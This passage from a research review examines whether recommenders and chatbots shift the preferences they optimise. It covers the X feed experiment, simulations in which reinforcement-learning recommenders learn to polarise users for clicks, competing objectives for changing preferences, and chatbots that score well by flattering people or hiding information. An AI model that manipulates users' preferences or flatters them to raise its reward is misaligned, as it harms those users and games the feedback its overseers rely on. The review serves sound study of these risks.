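This is much weaker evidence about drift over years. The three main experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Suppose a session moves a viewer by 0.001, far too little to detect. If these shifts add up, 200 sessions move her by 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale. If half of the accumulated shift fades before each new session, the total never exceeds 0.002. Measuring a single session cannot distinguish these two cases, yet the viewer would drift only in the first. Theorem 2 also needs reinforcement to continue at the extremes, and five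 videos cannot move anyone there from moderate opinions.

### Seven weeks on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment that found effects on attitudes. The researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it.

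Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party identification and hostility between parties did not change detectably. In a summary for the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks.

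Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. Users whom the experiment switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

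This is the most direct evidence here for a loop in which recommendations change what users do and their actions change what they see later. But the loop works partly through the list of accounts a user follows, which X stores, whereas in the 2019 model the only thing about the user that changes is her interests. Users may also follow accounts to see more posts from them, without liking the subject any more than before.

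Differences between the two groups could also explain the asymmetry. The experiment compared people who had chosen different feeds beforehand, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The 24% who had started on the chronological feed may have been easier to influence. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but the groups could differ in ways they did not measure.

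The results also do not show that opinions reinforce themselves. The researchers asked about policy priorities and current events only at the end, so they could not tell whether the gap was still growing or had levelled off. The shift also went in one direction. X's algorithm promoted conservative content, and Republicans and independents appeared to account for the effect, while Democrats' views hardly changed. A feed that favours one side can produce this pattern even if opinions do not reinforce themselves.

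An experiment during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. The X results weaken the inference that the algorithms had not affected those attitudes earlier. If algorithms lastingly change which accounts people follow, switching them off for a few months is a poor test of what they did before. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes another effect the experiment could miss. Algorithms may also influence attitudes by rewarding some kinds of posts, which changes what people write. An experiment that changes the feeds of a small share of users leaves that effect in place for everyone.

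### Adding variety, and users who leave

Whether exploration works in practice depends on how users respond to it. In a randomised test on Spotify, Anderson and colleagues found that ranking songs by predicted relevance worked well for all listeners, but mattered much more for those with narrow tastes than for those with varied ones. Exploration would therefore worsen recommendations more for listeners with narrow tastes, whom it is supposed to help, than for listeners whose tastes are already broad.

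Among equally active Spotify users, those with varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year than those with narrow listening, and free users with varied listening were up to 35 points more likely to become subscribers. Anderson and colleagues caution that varied listening and loyalty may both be signs of enthusiasm for music. If variety does keep people subscribed, a system that optimises immediate streams could lose Spotify customers, and the customers kept through exploration could make up for any streams lost in the short term.

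A site that adds variety may broaden what its users watch without changing their opinions or tastes. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges increased consumption of balanced news but had no detectable effect on attitudes.

Users can also stop watching. In Liu and colleagues' gun control experiment, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less if the system then offered mostly conservative videos. In the 2019 model, the user can refuse an item, which may deepen her dislike of it, but she cannot stop using the system.

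## The debate on AI systems that shape the preferences they optimise

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system rewarded for clicks can gain by making its users more predictable. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, link this concern to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. A recommender trained this way may learn to choose items both for how well they suit the user now and for their long-term influence on her.

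Suppose a user clicks on half of the news stories a site normally shows her. The site could instead start with 20 stories that change her interests. She would click on only 20% of these, but would then click on 80% of a narrower kind of story. Over 100 stories, the site gets 50 clicks if it leaves her interests alone and 4 + 64 = 68 if it changes them. A long-horizon system, which optimises total clicks, therefore has an incentive to change her interests, known as an influence incentive. A myopic system, which optimises only the next click, would never show her the first 20 stories because she is less likely to click on each of them than on a normal story.

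### Side effects and incentives

A recommender can change its users even when doing so does not raise its score, or have an incentive to change them but never learn how. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive as present if a behaviour would raise the system's score. The incentive is revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given unlimited training, and hidden if it would not. A system may still fail to act on a revealed incentive, for example because it has too little data.

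The bandits in the 2019 simulations change users only as a side effect. Stronger interests would bring more clicks, which creates an incentive to strengthen them, but Thompson sampling and UCB treat each item's click rate as fixed and cannot predict how their choices will change the user. The Optimal Oracle does choose items by how fast they change the user, but only because Jiang and colleagues programmed it to.

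The 2019 paper is therefore not evidence that recommenders learn to manipulate people, and two later papers on that problem cite it for narrower points. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites it to support the claim that even myopic systems can influence users in undesirable ways. This is fair as a claim about what could happen, but the simulated users drift because of a rule that Jiang and colleagues wrote. Carroll and colleagues also list the 2019 paper among simulations with hand-written user behaviour, which they want to replace with behaviour learned from data. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite it only as an earlier example of a similar causal structure, in which recommendations affect a user's hidden interests, which then affect her later clicks.

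### Three simulated experiments

Krueger and colleagues tested whether a change in the training method could reveal a hidden incentive. Their simulated recommender predicted which type of article a user would click on and put that type in the top position. The recommender could change its audience in two ways. Putting an article at the top always raised the user's interest in its topic, and how often each type of user came back depended on how much that type liked the top article.

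In the basic version, the recommender learned only to improve its current predictions. In the other version, 20 recommenders trained in parallel, and every ten steps an outer loop replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. None of the recommenders planned ahead, but when one happened to make its users more predictable, it scored better and the outer loop copied it. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster and users' interests shifted faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the outer loop increased the shift only among those that were right more than 60% of the time.

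The researchers stress that the shift occurs "by construction", so the experiment shows only that the outer loop can increase it. They also tried moving the recommenders between copies of the environment, so that each one's influence benefited the next recommender there. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the recommendation task. The cause of the extra shift is therefore uncertain, because moving the recommenders should have reduced any shift that came from benefiting from their own earlier influence.

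Carroll and colleagues compared myopic and long-horizon training. Each simulated user made ten choices, and users' preferences shifted towards those they expected the available content to satisfy. The researchers designed users with certain preferences to choose less randomly, so a system could raise engagement by moving users towards those preferences. They acknowledge choosing a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on this incentive.

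The table gives three scores for the items users chose, based on the preferences they had at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

| System | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
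| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but from content that users would have valued at slightly below zero when they started. The penalty added the last two scores to the training objective, so it is unsurprising that those scores improved. It reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight loss. With the penalty, the myopic system improved on all three scores, although the researchers call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

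The researchers also trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories to predict how preferences would change, so that they would not have to write user behaviour by hand. The network ranked the long-horizon systems with and without the penalty in the correct order, but it overestimated the one without, giving it a score by initial preferences of 1.28 instead of −0.08. The method still depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The researchers had also written the simulated users' behaviour by hand, so the test does not establish that the method would work on real people.

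Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a system to make 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They built polarisation into the simulation by having content from the opposing side raise a left-wing or right-wing user's chance of later clicking on her own side's content, up to 75%. They based this rule loosely on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Their strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing content and a 10% chance for each of the other sources.

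The system used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the total future reward from each action. With left-wing users, it began with mostly left-wing and centrist content, which helped it identify their views. In the second quarter of the session it showed them mostly right-wing content, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it gained clicks by showing them left-wing content. It learned the reverse strategy for right-wing users. It showed the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, content that matched her initial preferences. This contrast is good evidence that the system had learned to exploit the polarisation rule.

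A simpler system that recommended at random for ten steps, then kept to the source with the most clicks per showing, received about as much reward as the polarising strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly led to the polarising strategy despite this alternative. The result also suggests that a site could give up the strategy and lose little reward. But about a third of the simpler system's random choices also showed left-wing and right-wing users content from the opposing side, so the experiment does not measure the reward a site would receive with no polarisation at all.

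### Whether shorter horizons help

If planning ahead gives a system an incentive to change people, one remedy is to make it myopic by shortening its planning horizon. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, identify three ways the horizon affects influence, not all of which favour a short horizon.

- **A short horizon rules out slow strategies.** A system that trains on five-step sequences cannot learn a form of influence that takes ten steps.
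- **It can make influence unprofitable.** In the news example, the site loses 0.3 clicks on each of the first 20 stories and gains 0.3 on each later one, so changing the user pays only over more than 40 stories.
- **It can hide long-term costs.** Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less, which reduces later rewards. A myopic system would choose it every time, while a long-horizon system could learn to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

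Carroll and colleagues also consider users whose preferences can change permanently. They prove that if the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change.

Making a system myopic is also harder than it sounds. In one of the simpler tests by Krueger and colleagues, an action reduced the learner's reward by half a point immediately and increased it by a full point at the next step. A Q-learner set to ignore future rewards should have avoided that action, but in three of five runs it kept choosing it 80–90% of the time. Because the learner tended to repeat its actions, the delayed point usually arrived as it took the same action again, so the action appeared to produce an immediate gain.

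Even a truly myopic system can cause drift as a side effect, as the 2019 bandits did.

### Whose preferences should count

A system could instead optimise an objective that accounts for changing preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious in at least one of their examples.

| Objective | What the system optimises | Main weakness |
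|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, by the user's preferences at that step | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Every step, by her preferences at the end | Ignores objections she had earlier |
| Initial reward | Every step, by her preferences at the start | Can hold her to outdated preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | Every step, by the preferences she would have had without the system | Cannot help her improve on those preferences, and can still reward influence |
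| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, as long as her preferences change just as they would without the system | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | Can reward clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Outcomes at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences she could have | May permit only inaction |

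Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

One example shows why it is difficult to choose which preferences an AI system should optimise. Bob does not want the system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. No policy is best under both his initial and his later preferences. An objective that counts his later preferences can reward the system for changing him, but if a policy must be acceptable under both sets, the system can only stay inactive. Optimising his initial preferences gives the intuitively right answer only if he was not a conspiracy theorist to begin with. If he was, the system would keep him one even if he later began to change his mind.

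A system that ignores later preferences can still have an incentive to change people. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimises his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet, changing his preferences and making him unhappy. These examples are constructed, so one of the eight objectives might still work acceptably on a particular site.

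Several of the objectives also need a baseline for how a person would have changed without the system. Initial preferences are a poor baseline because people change for good reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics on her own, but whose recommender rarely shows her political content because its model of her is outdated.

Carroll and colleagues proposed "natural" change as an alternative in 2022. Ideally, this would be how someone's preferences would develop if she could consider all the available content herself. Since nobody can observe that, they used random recommendations as an approximation. But a user who meets the conditions of Theorem 2 also drifts to an extreme under random recommendations, only more slowly. For her, comparing a recommender with this baseline would measure how much it speeds up the drift, without counting the drift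 itself as a problem. Random recommendations also depend on the catalogue, so a site with mostly extreme videos would have an extreme baseline.

Removing the recommender altogether does not give a baseline free of its influence either. In the X experiment, the algorithm changed which accounts people followed, and those changes would have continued to affect their chronological feeds.

### From recommenders to chatbots

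Chatbots can create a similar loop when companies train them on people's responses. Carroll and colleagues compare this training to the final-reward objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A chatbot can therefore score well by flattering people or hiding information. Williams and colleagues (ICLR 2025) experimented with language models trained on user feedback. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites their experiment as evidence that reinforcing feedback loops already occur.

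Qiu and colleagues study whether such a loop could entrench false beliefs across a population. In their mathematical model, people repeatedly make noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and combine them with an AI's estimate. They treat that estimate as independent evidence, although the AI based it partly on their beliefs. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

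Suppose there are N − 1 people, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Each round trip between the people and the AI multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is at most 1, the group converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates only steadily, so the evidence never corrects early errors and the group does not converge on the truth.

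With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. The threshold is this low because the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If it instead divided a total weight of 1 among the 100 people, lock-in would require each person to trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem also gives no estimate of how far from the truth the group ends up, and averaging many people's early measurements could bring the group close to it.

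Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to simulate 100 people with views on four contested questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that summarised the group's views and sent the summary back to the group. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and that trust is an important part of the loop.

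Qiu and colleagues found only partial support for their hypothesis in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models on another site. They analysed moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages over a year. The variety of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers do not know why the drops occurred. The study also measures what people typed, which can change when they use a chatbot for different tasks, even if their beliefs stay the same.

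As in the 2019 model, people's responses to a chatbot affect what it later shows them, which can affect their next responses. But the recommender in the 2019 model learns about one user, so two people who start with the same interests can drift to opposite extremes, while a chatbot that learns from everyone may make people more alike. Lock-in also differs from degeneracy because beliefs stop changing under lock-in. And since a chatbot writes its own answers, the 2019 remedy of adding new items does not directly apply.

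Personal assistants could cause lock-in separately for each user. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that pulls a user towards its record of her past values while her social environment steadily changes. At their default settings, their formula puts her values 40 steps behind the environment, compared with 20 without the assistant's influence. They assume the environment determines which values serve her best, so falling behind always counts as a loss, but resisting a change in social norms may sometimes be right.

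Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, should govern how those systems change preferences as well as how well they satisfy them. They propose five constraints. An AI system should not:

- create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper values
- lead her to outcomes she would later reject
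- change her preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline
- worsen factual errors that shape her preferences
- close off her options when it is unsure what she wants

The limit on influence resembles the cap on showings discussed earlier. But a limit relative to a baseline would not prevent degeneracy if the baseline drifted. Testing for what the user would later reject has the same weakness as final reward, because the system may have changed the preferences she uses to judge the outcome.

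Kanwal and Tran do not test their proposal, and they acknowledge that choosing a baseline requires a value judgement. They suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They also reject non-intervention as a universal standard, because helping someone with an addiction may require changing what she wants.
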